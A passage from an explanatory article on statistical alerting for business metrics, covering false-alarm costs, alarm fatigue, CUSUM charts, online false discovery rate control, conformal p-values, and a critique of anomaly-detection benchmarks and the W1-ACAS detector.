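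The cost rule suggests ranking business metrics by the probability of a fault multiplied by the cost of missing it. Suppose that Tuesday's newsletter sign-ups were 3 SDs below forecast, and that a missed fault there costs $500. With the same base rate and fault size, the chance of a fault is 45%, so ignoring the drop would cost $223 on average. Ignoring the shop's 9,100 orders, with an 11% chance of a $5,000 loss, would cost about $550 on average. The orders should rank first, although the sign-ups have the smaller p-value.

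### How people respond to false alarms

The calculations assume that staff investigate every alert they receive, or at least the most important ones. This is doubtful when most alerts are false, although nearly all the evidence comes from fields other than business metrics.

In intensive care, *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that under 23% of alarms call for action. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult units. In one survey covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites a finding that fatigue increases as the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%.

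These results show the direction of the effect, but a shop can't use them to choose the width of its band. The 93% is self-reported by nurses, not a count of ignored alarms. A nurse also hears hundreds of alarms in a shift, while an analyst may get ten emails a day. However, the 95% band in the shop's example has a precision of 12%, which is lower than the share of useful alarms in intensive care.

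In two experiments from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looked for hazards in road scenes after hearing a warning sound. When the warnings' only errors were in timing, they sped up detection by about 0.4 seconds, even when only 80% were reliable. When the errors included false alarms, the warnings gave no benefit at any level of reliability. But the experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, so the false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

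IT operations are closer to business monitoring. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. One cause was thresholds so tight that normal fluctuations crossed them. Yu and colleagues proposed improvements to 1,174 alert rules, and engineers accepted 32% of the proposals.

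At Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform, engineers could take no useful action on 80% of the alerts from the online store's search engine. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *Bian Que* that this share fell to 15%, and the total number of alerts fell by 75%, after Kuaishou introduced AI agents that check software releases, inspect the system regularly and diagnose alerts. For every 100 alerts before the change, 20 were useful. Afterwards there were 25 alerts, of which about 21 were useful, so almost the entire reduction came from alerts that engineers could not usefully act on.

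The average time to fix a problem also fell by more than half. But the agents supplied a diagnosis with each alert, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The comparison is also between one month before the change and six months after it, with no control group.

The evidence for business metrics is mostly anecdotal. In *More relevant Alerts* (2018), a heavy user of Adobe's alerts wrote that 95% of the hourly ones were irrelevant, so the team had switched them all off. The user also complained that daily alerts came too late for anything critical. The team's situation matches the "no alerts at all" row of the cost table, at least for hourly faults.

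The cost formula can allow for ignored alerts. If staff investigate only a share g of the alerts, chosen more or less at random, false alarms cost g times as much and the effective detection probability is g × D. In the $5,000 case, the 95% band costs $19.68 a day when staff investigate every alert and about $34.80 when they investigate half. The 99% band costs $27.50 a day when they investigate every alert, so the 95% band is cheaper only if they investigate more than about 74% of the 95% band's alerts.

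A company can measure g from its own records. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts that nobody made a decision on, and treats a rate above the team's tolerance as a sign of alert fatigue. If the shop's alert emails had buttons for "fault", "no fault" and "not checked", the shop could use three months of clicks to calculate its uninvestigated rate and precision and make a first estimate of its base rate.

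## Combining evidence across days and metrics

A fault that removes 5% of the shop's orders rarely pushes a day's total outside the band, but over a week it removes 3,500 orders and affects seven forecast errors in a row. A rule that considers several days together can find such a fault sooner than one that judges each day alone. A company with 1,000 metrics can also combine evidence across metrics to limit false alarms and to recognise when many alerts have one cause.

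### A fault that lasts two days

A persistence rule raises an alert only after several breaches in a row. Suppose the forecast stays at 10,000 orders a day while a fault removes 1,000 orders, or 2.5 SDs, on each of two days. The table compares a persistence rule with two alternatives. All three have a false alarm rate of 0.25% a day if errors on different days are independent.

| Rule | Limit for the shop | Calculation | Chance of catching the fault |
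|---|---|---|---|
| Two breaches in a row of the 95% band | ±784 on both days | 0.705 × 0.705 | 50% |
| A breach of a wider band on either day | ±1,209 | 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 | 51% |
| The sum of the two errors is too large | ±1,710 for the sum | Φ(3.54 − 3.02) | 70% |

A persistence rule that requires breaches on two consecutive days cuts false alarms from 5% to 0.25%. Widening the band to ±1,209 cuts them just as much and gives a 30% chance of an alert on the first day of a fault, while the persistence rule nearly always has to wait for the second. If the fault lasts only one day, the wider band still catches it 30% of the time, compared with 7% for the persistence rule, which also needs a chance breach on the day before or after.

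The sum does best because it uses the size of both errors. Errors of −1,500 and −700 don't trigger the persistence rule, since −700 is inside the 95% band, but they add up to −2,200, well beyond the limit for the sum. Adding the second day doubles the orders lost to the fault, from 1,000 to 2,000, but raises the SD of the error only from 400 to 566.

These rates hold only if errors are independent, and in practice breaches often come in runs. If 30% of breaches are followed by another (close to the 28% in the earlier backtest example), the persistence rule raises a false alarm on 5% × 30% = 1.5% of days. That is six times the intended rate, or 15 false alarms a day on 1,000 metrics instead of 2.5.

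A correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring errors also roughly triples the summed test's false alarm rate, to 0.8%. The shop can fix this by measuring the SD of past two-day sums directly. That SD would be about 645 orders, which raises the limit to 1,950 and lowers the chance of catching the fault from 70% to 53%. For any rule that combines days, the shop should backtest the whole rule and count its alerts, because backtesting the band alone won't reveal this problem.

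### Cumulative sums

A two-day sum suits a two-day fault, but nobody knows in advance how long a fault will last. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps adding up errors as long as they point the same way. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, gives the formulas for both directions. For drops in orders, with eₜ as the forecast error in SDs, the rule is:

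Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − eₜ − k)

The chart raises an alert when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The best k is half the size of the shift the company wants to detect. On normal days, subtracting k pulls the sum towards zero, and only a real drop larger than k pushes it up steadily. Resetting negative sums to zero stops a run of good days from hiding a later fault.

Suppose the shop wants to detect losses of 1 SD, or 400 orders a day, so k is 0.5. It sets h at 5.07. The forecast is 10,000 every day:

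| Day | Orders | Error in SDs | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9,800 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 9,300 | −1.75 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 9,600 | −1.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 9,300 | −1.75 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 9,500 | −1.25 | 4.50 |
| 7 | 9,400 | −1.50 | 5.50 |

All seven counts are inside the 95% band, but the CUSUM raises an alert on day 7. The estimated start of the loss is the day after the sum was last zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, estimates the daily loss as k plus the sum divided by the number of days since the last zero, which here is 0.5 + 5.5/7 = 1.29 SDs, or 514 orders.

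### The price of waiting

The average run length is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For independent daily checks against a band, it is one divided by the false alarm rate, so 20 days for a 95% band and 100 for a 99% band. For a one-sided CUSUM, Bourazas gives an approximation by Siegmund, with b = h + 1.166:

average run length ≈ [exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1] / (2k²)

Replacing k with k minus the size of the shift gives the average number of days the chart takes to detect that shift. The table uses the values of h that Bourazas lists for k = 0.5. The last column is for a single lower limit with the same time between false alarms.

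| Average days between false alarms | h | CUSUM: days to detect a loss of 1 SD | Lower limit: days to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.85 | 6.1 | 11 |
| 200 | 3.50 | 7.3 | 17 |
| 500 | 4.39 | 9.1 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 5.07 | 10.5 | 55 |

Raising h to reduce false alarms from one in 100 days to one in 1,000 delays detection by 4.4 days. If each lost order costs $5, that delay costs about $8,800 per fault, while avoiding nine false alarms in 1,000 days saves $900. The shop should prefer the lower h unless such faults happen less than once in about 27 years.

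A CUSUM detects small shifts sooner than a band but is slightly slower for large ones. The textbook chapter compares a 3 SD band with a two-sided CUSUM that has k = 0.5 and h = 5. On average, the band takes 44 days to detect a shift of 1 SD and the CUSUM takes 10. For a shift of 3 SDs, the band takes 2.0 days and the CUSUM 2.6. The chapter recommends running both charts, or using an exponentially weighted average of recent values as a compromise.

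Each extra rule adds its own false alarms. According to the textbook chapter, older sets of extra rules, which look for patterns inside the band, sharply shorten the time between false alarms. For example, one such rule raises an alert after nine days in a row on the same side of the forecast. On its own, it gives a false alarm about every 511 days. Adding it to a 3 SD band shortens the average time between false alarms from 370 days to roughly 215.

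Correlated errors are an even bigger problem for a CUSUM than for a two-day rule. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a nominal run length of 200 days, Bourazas gives an actual run length of 38 days when neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to chart forecast errors instead of raw values, because a good forecast removes most of the correlation.

However, a forecast that adapts can also remove a fault's effect from the errors. Suppose a fault lowers daily orders by 400 and the forecast uses exponential smoothing with a parameter of 0.2. The average error is 1 SD on the first day, 0.8 on the second and 0.64 on the third. After subtracting k, these errors add up to about 0.95 before the sum starts to fall, well short of an h of 5. The shop can feed the CUSUM with errors from forecasts made two or more weeks earlier, which a new fault has not yet affected. Those errors are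 larger and more correlated, so the shop would have to choose h by backtesting.

### Many metrics on the same day

A company that runs a one-sided CUSUM on each of 1,000 metrics, with a run length of 1,000 days, gets about one false alarm a day. This fixes the number of false alarms, but says nothing about their share of all alerts. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, controls that share instead. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, give the steps for N p-values and a target false discovery rate α:

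1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with a threshold of α × i / N.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is no greater than its threshold, and flag that metric and every metric with a smaller p-value.

Suppose the company checks ten metrics on Tuesday with a target of 10%:

| Rank | Metric | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newsletter sign-ups | 0.2% | 1% |
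| 2 | Orders | 2.4% | 2% |
| 3 | App visits | 2.9% | 3% |
| 4 to 10 | Seven others | 12% or more | 4% to 10% |

Rank 3 is the last to meet its threshold, so the procedure flags sign-ups, orders and app visits, even though the p-value for orders, 2.4%, is above its own threshold of 2%. If the p-value for app visits had been 5%, the procedure would have flagged only sign-ups. Whether 9,100 orders raises an alert depends on the other metrics because one false alarm is a smaller share of three alerts than of one.

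With 1,000 independent metrics and nothing wrong, the procedure has a 10% chance of raising any alert, while 99% bands raise ten a day. If ten metrics have faults of 2.5 SDs, it finds about one of them at a 10% target and about three at a 50% target. If the faults are 5 SDs, it finds nearly all ten at the 10% target, with about one false alarm. The procedure suits a company with many metrics and large faults, but a 10% target leaves most smaller faults undetected.

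The guarantee applies to each day separately, so most alerts over a longer period can still be false. Suppose the company has a fault on one day in 50 and always catches it. In 100 days, it gets about two real alerts. If each of the other 98 days has a 10% chance of a false alert, about ten of them will have one. At least five out of six alerts over the whole period are then false, even though the false discovery rate is at most 10% every day.

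### Controlling false discoveries over time

To control the share of alerts that are false over a longer period, we have to decide whether to alert on each p-value as it arrives, without knowing the later ones. Statisticians call this online testing. Foster and Stine proposed the first method, alpha investing, which keeps a running allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each alert restores some.

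LORD, from Javanmard and Montanari, is a simple version whose name stands for "levels based on recent discovery". In its simplest form, the threshold for the p-value depends only on the number of days m since the last alert:

threshold = b₀ × γₘ, where γₘ = 0.0772 × ln(max(m, 2)) / (m × e^√(ln m))

The values of γ fall steadily and add up to 1. Before the first alert, a smaller starting budget w₀ replaces b₀. For a target of 5%, Javanmard and Montanari set w₀ to 0.005 and b₀ to 0.045. On a normal day, the chance of a false alarm is at most that day's threshold. The thresholds after an alert add up to at most 0.045, so the expected number of false alarms up to and including the next alert is also at most 0.045.

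For the shop, the thresholds are:

| Days since the last alert | Threshold | Equivalent band | Chance of catching a loss of 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | ±1,214 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.018% | ±1,501 | 11% |
| 30 | 0.006% | ±1,602 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.002% | ±1,712 | 4% |
| 365 | 0.0005% | ±1,827 | 2% |

If no alert arrives, the threshold keeps shrinking towards zero, and even large faults eventually go unnoticed. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, call this "alpha-death". They call the opposite problem "piggybacking", in which past alerts increase the error budget so much that a series of false alerts can follow. In their improved version, LORD++, every past alert adds to the threshold. Seven alerts from a week-long outage would roughly double the threshold on the day after it ended.

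Part of the shrinkage is unavoidable. If a real alert comes every 200 days and only 5% of alerts may be false, the shop can have only one false alarm in about 3,800 days, which requires a band of about ±1,460 under any rule. LORD's threshold shrinks further because it has no lower limit.

### Keeping the threshold above zero

Ramdas and colleagues suggested giving old decisions less weight, by multiplying each one by a factor δ for every day that has passed. When the thresholds became too low, their method would stop testing for a while and then resume. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, object that such a pause would miss even the most extreme values, and that no theory guarantees the false discovery rate after the restart. Three of the four worked at Amazon Research. Their rule for LORD keeps testing with a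 minimum threshold:

αₜ = α × η × max(γₜ, 1 − δ) + α × Σ δᵐ × γₘ

The sum runs over all past alerts, and m is the age of each in days. The smoothing constant η is a small positive number that is added to the count of alerts when calculating the false discovery rate. The threshold never falls below α × η × (1 − δ). With a target α of 10%, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, this minimum is 0.1%, equivalent to a 99.9% band.

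The guarantee limits only a smoothed rate, which is the discounted number of false alarms divided by the sum of η and the discounted number of alerts. In a year without faults, the minimum threshold of 0.1% produces about 0.37 false alarms. Every alert is false, but the smoothed rate stays below 10% because η, which is 1 here, dominates the denominator. The 10% target therefore does not guarantee 90% precision. When faults of 2.5 SDs occur on 0.1% of days, a 99.9% band has a precision of only about 18%.

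The basic version assumes that p-values on normal days are correct and independent of the others. Rebjock and colleagues relax this to local dependence, in which each p-value may depend only on those from the last L days. An alert then raises later thresholds only after a delay of L days, and the method controls the ratio of expected false alarms to expected alerts instead of the expected ratio of false alarms to alerts. Rules that allow any kind of dependence divide the thresholds by a number that grows without limit, so they also lead to alpha-death.

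The study tested the rules on 100 simulated series of 20,000 values for each share of anomalies, from 0.01% to 90%, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. As anomalies became rarer, the ordinary rules stopped finding them. The versions with decay still found a substantial fraction and kept the discounted false discovery rate under control, though their ordinary precision fell.

The second test used server data in which 4.16% of time points were anomalous, far more than in most business data. Neither type of rule met the ordinary target exactly, but both came much closer to the discounted one. The decay versions found more anomalies at the same actual false discovery rate. The p-values came from a simple bell curve fitted to recent values, which probably explains some of the misses.

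In the appendix's simulations, the decay rules gave about the same trade-off between precision and detection as a fixed threshold. Their advantage is that the user can set a target in advance without labelled anomalies. A shop that can estimate how often faults occur and how large they are can instead set a fixed band from the cost formula and lose little.

A fixed threshold needs to account for the detection probability as well as the base rate. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) gives a threshold of πα/(1 + π − α), where π is the known share of anomalies and α is the target share of alerts that are false. With 1% anomalies and a 10% target, the threshold is 0.11%. For faults of 2.5 SDs, the detector would then catch only 22% of the faults, and about a third of its alerts would be false. The formula meets its target only if the detector catches nearly all the faults.

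In a test on New York taxi data with a 20% target, *e-GAI* (2025) found that 26.1% of the points flagged by LORD++ and 36.1% of those flagged by SAFFRON, a related rule, lay outside the labelled anomalies. Two rules proposed in the paper stayed just under 20%, and one of them flagged about as many points as LORD++. One dataset can't establish that the proposed rules are better, but the test shows that a rule can miss its stated target on real data.

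Controlling the false discovery rate across many cumulative sums causes a similar problem. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the limits have to rise over time, so a late change can take very long to detect. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that if a company controls only the run length, every change it reports can be false. For a permanent monitoring system, a fixed number of false alarms a week is the more practical target, as long as the company also measures precision.

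### P-values from ranked errors

All these procedures need correct p-values, often extremely small ones, and the bell curve is least reliable there. Conformal p-values avoid assuming a distribution. With n past errors, the p-value of a new error is:

p = (1 + number of past errors at least as large) / (n + 1)

In the earlier example with 19 past errors, only one, 910, was larger than Tuesday's 900, so the p-value is 2/20 = 10%.

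A p-value computed from n past errors can't be below 1/(n + 1), which can be too high when there are many metrics. With a year of errors for each of 1,000 metrics, the smallest possible p-value is 0.27%, while the first Benjamini-Hochberg threshold at a 10% target is 0.01%. The threshold rises by 0.01% with each rank, so the procedure can't flag fewer than 28 metrics on the same day. If only one metric failed, it would raise no alert, however large the drop.

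Pooling errors from similar metrics helps, but it makes the p-values dependent. If the shared record happens to contain few large errors, every p-value that uses it is too small. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) compares this to a trial that tests several treatments against one control group. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a record of n errors, two such p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 when n is 1,000.

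The correlation between p-values is tiny, but its effect adds up when a test combines many of them. Fisher's method adds their logarithms to test whether anything is wrong. Bates and colleagues calculate that when Fisher's method combines three times as many p-values as there are past errors, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of records of past errors, the rate is about 72% or more.

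Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below the target under this kind of dependence, because the p-values tend to be too small or too large together. As with conformal bands, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of past errors. Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of these sets. With 1,000 past errors, the adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8% and the smallest possible one from 0.1% to 0.46%. For 1,000 metrics at a 10% target, this raises the number of metrics that must have record errors together from 10 to 46.

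*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes `nonconform`, a software library that calculates conformal p-values and passes them to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In an example on the public Shuttle dataset, with 1,000 calibration values and a 20% target for the false discovery rate, 18% of the alerts were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. The result assumes exchangeable data.

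The proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure may no longer apply after the usual fixes, such as weighting past errors by how closely their days resemble the day being tested. According to *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), the same is true of reusing the training data to get more errors.

The library can also accumulate conformal p-values over time. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each day by, for example, 0.5/√p, where p is that day's p-value. A p-value of 2.4% multiplies the score by 3.2, while one of 50% multiplies it by 0.7. If the daily p-values are valid given the past and nothing has changed, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Four consecutive days with Tuesday's p-value of 2.4% would raise the score from 1 to above 100.

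The score shrinks on normal days, so after a quiet year it would typically take more than 60 anomalous days to reach 100. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero, and the library includes a version of the score that restarts for the same reason.

### One fault in many metrics

Suppose the shop tracks orders in total, for each of ten countries, for each of three types of device, and for each of the 30 combinations of country and device. A complete payment failure breaches the bands of all 44 metrics and triggers 44 alerts about one fault.

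The repeats also distort the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. If the company applies it to 1,000 metrics with a 10% target for the false discovery rate, the 44 correct alerts from one problem raise the p-value threshold enough to admit about five false alerts on other metrics. About 10% of the alerts are false, as intended, but staff have five false alarms to investigate along with the one real problem.

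Grouping the related metrics before testing avoids this. A simple method multiplies the smallest p-value in the group by the number of metrics, which is valid however strongly the metrics depend on one another. Rebjock and colleagues took the smallest p-value across a server's measurements without this correction. With 44 independent metrics, the smallest p-value falls below 1% on 36% of normal days.

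The multiplication makes the test conservative, especially when the metrics are nearly identical. A group alert can also hide a second fault, such as an app failure in France on the day that payments fail in Germany. The alert should therefore list every metric with a small p-value.

Adding up the errors of related metrics helps much less than adding up errors across days. Suppose a fault lowers both orders and revenue by 2.5 SDs. If their errors were independent, the combined drop would be 3.5 SDs. With a more realistic correlation of 0.9, it is only 2.6 SDs, because revenue adds little information beyond what orders already provide.

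The shop could instead alert at only one level. Suppose the ten countries are equally large and have independent errors, so each has an SD of about 126 orders. Each option in the table has a false alarm rate of about 1% a day:

| Fault | Total only | Countries only | Total and countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the orders from one country (500) | 9% | 75% | 69% |
| 10% of orders from every country (1,000) | 47% | 6% | 39% |

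Alerting only on the total misses most faults confined to one country, even large ones, while alerting only on individual countries misses most faults spread thinly across them. Using both, with half of the false alarms allotted to each level, detects slightly fewer faults of each kind than the better single level and far more than the worse one. In practice, countries share holidays and promotions, so the total would be noisier than this example assumes, which strengthens the case for monitoring the countries too.

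Monitoring all 44 metrics would also cover faults specific to one device, but each metric would need a wider band to keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%. If the shop monitors several levels, it can send one message per group or rank the alerts, as the online marketplace eBay does.

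## What tests and production reports show

Testing how a detector handles real outages and irregular data requires series in which people have marked the anomalies, because calculations with a bell curve can't show this. Martinez Gil and colleagues at IBM Research published such a test in April 2026. Their detector, W1-ACAS, combines a pretrained forecasting model, ranked past errors and weights that change with the series.

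### One detector from start to finish

W1-ACAS handles each new value in four steps:

1. The pretrained model reads the latest 52 values and forecasts the next 15. After a short start-up period, each new value has 15 forecasts, made 1 to 15 steps earlier, and so 15 absolute errors.
2. For each horizon, the software compares the new error with past errors at that horizon. The p-value is (1 + total weight of past errors at least as large) / (1 + total weight of all past errors).
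3. The software takes the median of the 15 p-values and raises an alert if it is at or below a threshold, such as 1%.
4. After every ten values, the software adjusts the weights.

If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary conformal p-value. The adjustment relies on correct p-values being spread evenly between 0 and 1 on normal days, so that 5% of them fall below 0.05 and half fall below 0.5. The software measures the departure from this pattern with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which here is the gap between a threshold and the share of p-values below it, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

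The software sorts the last ten p-values. The smallest should lie between 0 and 10%, the next between 10% and 20%, and so on. If the shop's errors have grown, the p-values bunch near zero. The software then gives more weight to large past errors and less to small ones, which raises the p-values.

Each weight belongs to an age, such as "seven days ago", not to a particular date. If a shop has large errors on Sundays, the weights at 7, 14 and 21 days could end up high, so each Sunday would be compared mainly with earlier Sundays.

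On daily data, though, the weights would hardly move. With IBM's settings, each update changes a weight by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a daily metric gets 36 updates a year. The weights start at 1 for the latest 99 errors and 0 for older ones, so the shop would in effect have an ordinary conformal band based on its last 99 errors. It would also wait about five and a half months for the first p-value, because the software needs 52 values for a forecast, 15 more for the longest horizon and then 99 errors.

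An alert goes out only when the median of the 15 p-values is low, so at least eight of them must be low. This makes false alarms rarer than the threshold suggests, but it can hide a small one-day fault, which may be no larger than the usual error of a forecast made two weeks ahead.

A lasting fault soon stops triggering alerts. With 99 past errors, an error larger than all of them has a p-value of 1/100, or 1%. If the next day's error is slightly smaller, its p-value is about 2%, because the first day's error is now in the record. A 1% threshold therefore gives one alert, and a 5% threshold about five. Martinez Gil and colleagues consider this quick adjustment an advantage because it limits repeated alarms, but it is a drawback for a shop that overlooks the first alert.

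### The false alarm figures

The IBM team tested W1-ACAS on seven public datasets against two simpler detectors that used the same forecasts. One fits a bell curve to the errors in an opening stretch of each series that contains no anomalies. The other ranks the errors from that stretch and never updates them. With forecasts from the TiRex model, the averages were:

| Detector | False positive rate | Calibration error |
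|---|---|---|
| W1-ACAS | 8.4% | 0.025 |
| Fixed conformal band | 10.7% | 0.038 |
| Gaussian band | 11.9% | 0.090 |

The false positive rate is the share of normal values that the detector flagged. The calibration error is the gap between that rate and the threshold in use. W1-ACAS had the lowest of both, but its false positive rate of 8.4% would produce a false alarm about every 12 days on one daily metric, or 84 a day on 1,000 metrics.

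The researchers also used the labels to choose the thresholds. For each series they tried 63 thresholds, from 0.1% to 100%, and kept the one with the best detection score. A company can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which values are anomalies.

This choice distorts the averages. On the Yahoo dataset, the false positive rate of W1-ACAS averaged 6.9%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across series. That is the largest possible for a rate with this average, so the detector must have flagged nearly every normal value in about 7% of the series and almost none in the rest. The series where it flagged nearly every normal value have almost no calibration error, because a threshold of 100% that flags 100% of normal values is perfectly calibrated.

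The study's results also average lower across the seven datasets than the rates in its summary, at 4.8% for W1-ACAS, 7.4% for the fixed conformal band and 9.0% for the Gaussian band. The methods rank in the same order, but the exact rates are uncertain.

A chart of false positive rates at low thresholds is more useful to a shop, because it covers a range of thresholds instead of one that the researchers picked for its detection score. W1-ACAS's false positive rate was usually closer to the threshold than those of the other two detectors, or below it. This is reasonable evidence that updating the error record improves calibration. It doesn't show that the learned weights are needed, because the tests on real data included no detector that just ranked the most recent errors. A simulation included one, but it ranked the last 2,000 errors on series whose level jumped every 500 steps, so it was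 bound to lag.

### How scores flatter weak detectors

W1-ACAS made its largest gain on the point-adjusted F1 score, which is also the least trustworthy measure in the study. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of anomalous points that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With point adjustment, a detector that flags any one point of a labelled anomaly gets credit for all of its points. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the original reasoning, which is that a person who receives one alert can look at the chart and find the rest of the anomaly. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) has a formula equivalent to:

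adjusted F1 = 2D / (2D + F + M)

D is the total length of the anomalies the detector flagged at least once, M is the total length of those it missed, and F is the number of normal points it flagged.

Suppose the shop counts orders every hour, and a payment fault lasts for 72 of the 720 hours in a month. A program that flags 5% of hours at random will flag about 4 hours of the fault and 32 normal hours, so its ordinary F1 is 0.07. But it has a 97.5% chance of flagging at least one hour of the fault. If it does, D is 72, M is 0 and the adjusted F1 is 144/176 = 0.82, although the program doesn't use the data. *Navigating the Metric Maze* suggests calculating precision before the adjustment, which gives the program a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18.

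The adjusted score also does not account for delay. An alert in the last hour of the fault raises the score as much as one in the first hour, although by the last hour the shop has lost three days of orders.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found that random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.891 on artificial labels. Lyu then tested the measures that researchers have adopted instead, on 250 series from a collection called the UCR Anomaly Archive. The test counted the series on which a random detector reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors:

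| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 41 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for flags near an anomaly, and a single random attempt typically scores 0.68. VUS-PR and VUS-ROC don't require choosing a threshold. To compute VUS-PR, the researcher lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall and measures the area under the curve. The calculation also allows for flags slightly before or after the anomaly and averages the results over several widths of this tolerance. VUS-ROC plots recall against the false positive rate instead.

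Random detectors gain little on VUS-PR, however often someone reruns them, because their precision stays near the share of anomalous points. Lyu recommends measures based on precision and recall and asks researchers to report how many attempts they made.

On TiRex forecasts, the IBM detectors scored as follows. AUC-PR is the same area as VUS-PR without the tolerance.

| Detector | Adjusted F1 | Affiliation F1 | AUC-PR | VUS-PR |
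|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1-ACAS | 0.925 | 0.897 | 0.344 | 0.438 |
| Fixed conformal band | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.308 | 0.429 |
| Gaussian band | 0.714 | 0.837 | 0.270 | 0.432 |

W1-ACAS leads the Gaussian band by 0.21 on adjusted F1 but by only 0.006 on VUS-PR, where scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25 between datasets. With forecasts from another model, TTM, the Gaussian band scores slightly higher, at 0.450 against 0.449. The 0.07 gap on AUC-PR suggests that W1-ACAS is somewhat better at identifying the exact anomalous points. The study provides stronger evidence that W1-ACAS is well calibrated than that it can tell faults from normal values.

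VUS-PR can also overrate a poor detector. On the Stock dataset, the Sub-KNN detector flagged 98% of normal points at its best threshold and had an AUC-PR of 0.083, yet its VUS-PR was 0.627. This is probably because the anomalies are single points scattered through the series, so the tolerance around them covers much of the data. A VUS-PR score is hard to interpret without the score of a random detector on the same dataset.

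### What the benchmarks contain

Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh, who created the UCR archive, argued in 2021 that flawed benchmarks were creating an illusion of progress in anomaly detection. One of their complaints was that a single line of code could find many of the anomalies in the benchmarks.

Anomalies are also too common in some test datasets. Lyu reports that the median share of anomalous points is 0.34% in the UCR archive but between 2.1% and 10.0% in five other well-known datasets. If 5% of the shop's days had a fault that removed 1,000 orders, alerts from its 99% band would have a precision of 71%. With faults on 0.34% of days, precision would be 14%.

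The series are also much longer than most business records. The median length in the UCR archive is about 30,000 values, which would be 82 years of daily orders. Every series in the IBM test starts with a stretch known to be free of anomalies, which few companies have.

Benchmark labels are less certain than they look. Zhang, Nie and Yuan (2020), in *Moving Metric Detection and Alerting System at eBay*, asked 38 colleagues to mark the points in daily business metrics that should trigger an alert. All of them used the same definition, but about half of the points that anyone marked did not have majority agreement among the people who saw the series. The researchers dropped those points from their test, which made it cleaner but removed the borderline cases, which are the hardest for a detector.

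Few benchmarks contain business metrics. *CAPMix* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a detector in use at Kuaishou, reports tests on eight datasets: four from computer systems, two from waterworks, one from a satellite, and the mixed UCR archive. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB) is closer to the shop's situation. According to *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), it has 58 series, including some from advertising, road traffic, cloud servers and Twitter, and some artificial ones.

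### Forecasts against other detectors

In a 2024 benchmark by Qinghua Liu and John Paparrizos, classical methods based on distance or density often beat more complex models. Martinez Gil and colleagues, who cite that benchmark, got mixed results in their own tests. The table compares VUS-PR for the two forecast-based detectors, using TiRex forecasts, and two detectors that don't forecast. Sub-PCA learns the main patterns in short stretches of a series and flags stretches that don't fit. MOMENT is a pretrained model that fills in hidden parts of a series and flags values far from its reconstruction.

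| Dataset | W1-ACAS | Gaussian band | Sub-PCA | MOMENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.699 | 0.546 | 0.125 | 0.233 |
| Stock | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.844 | 0.598 |
| NEK (industrial benchmark) | 0.453 | 0.513 | 0.705 | 0.583 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.371 | 0.501 |
| IOPS (internet services) | 0.296 | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.337 |
| WSD (web services) | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.102 | 0.394 |
| NAB (mixed) | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.427 | 0.407 |

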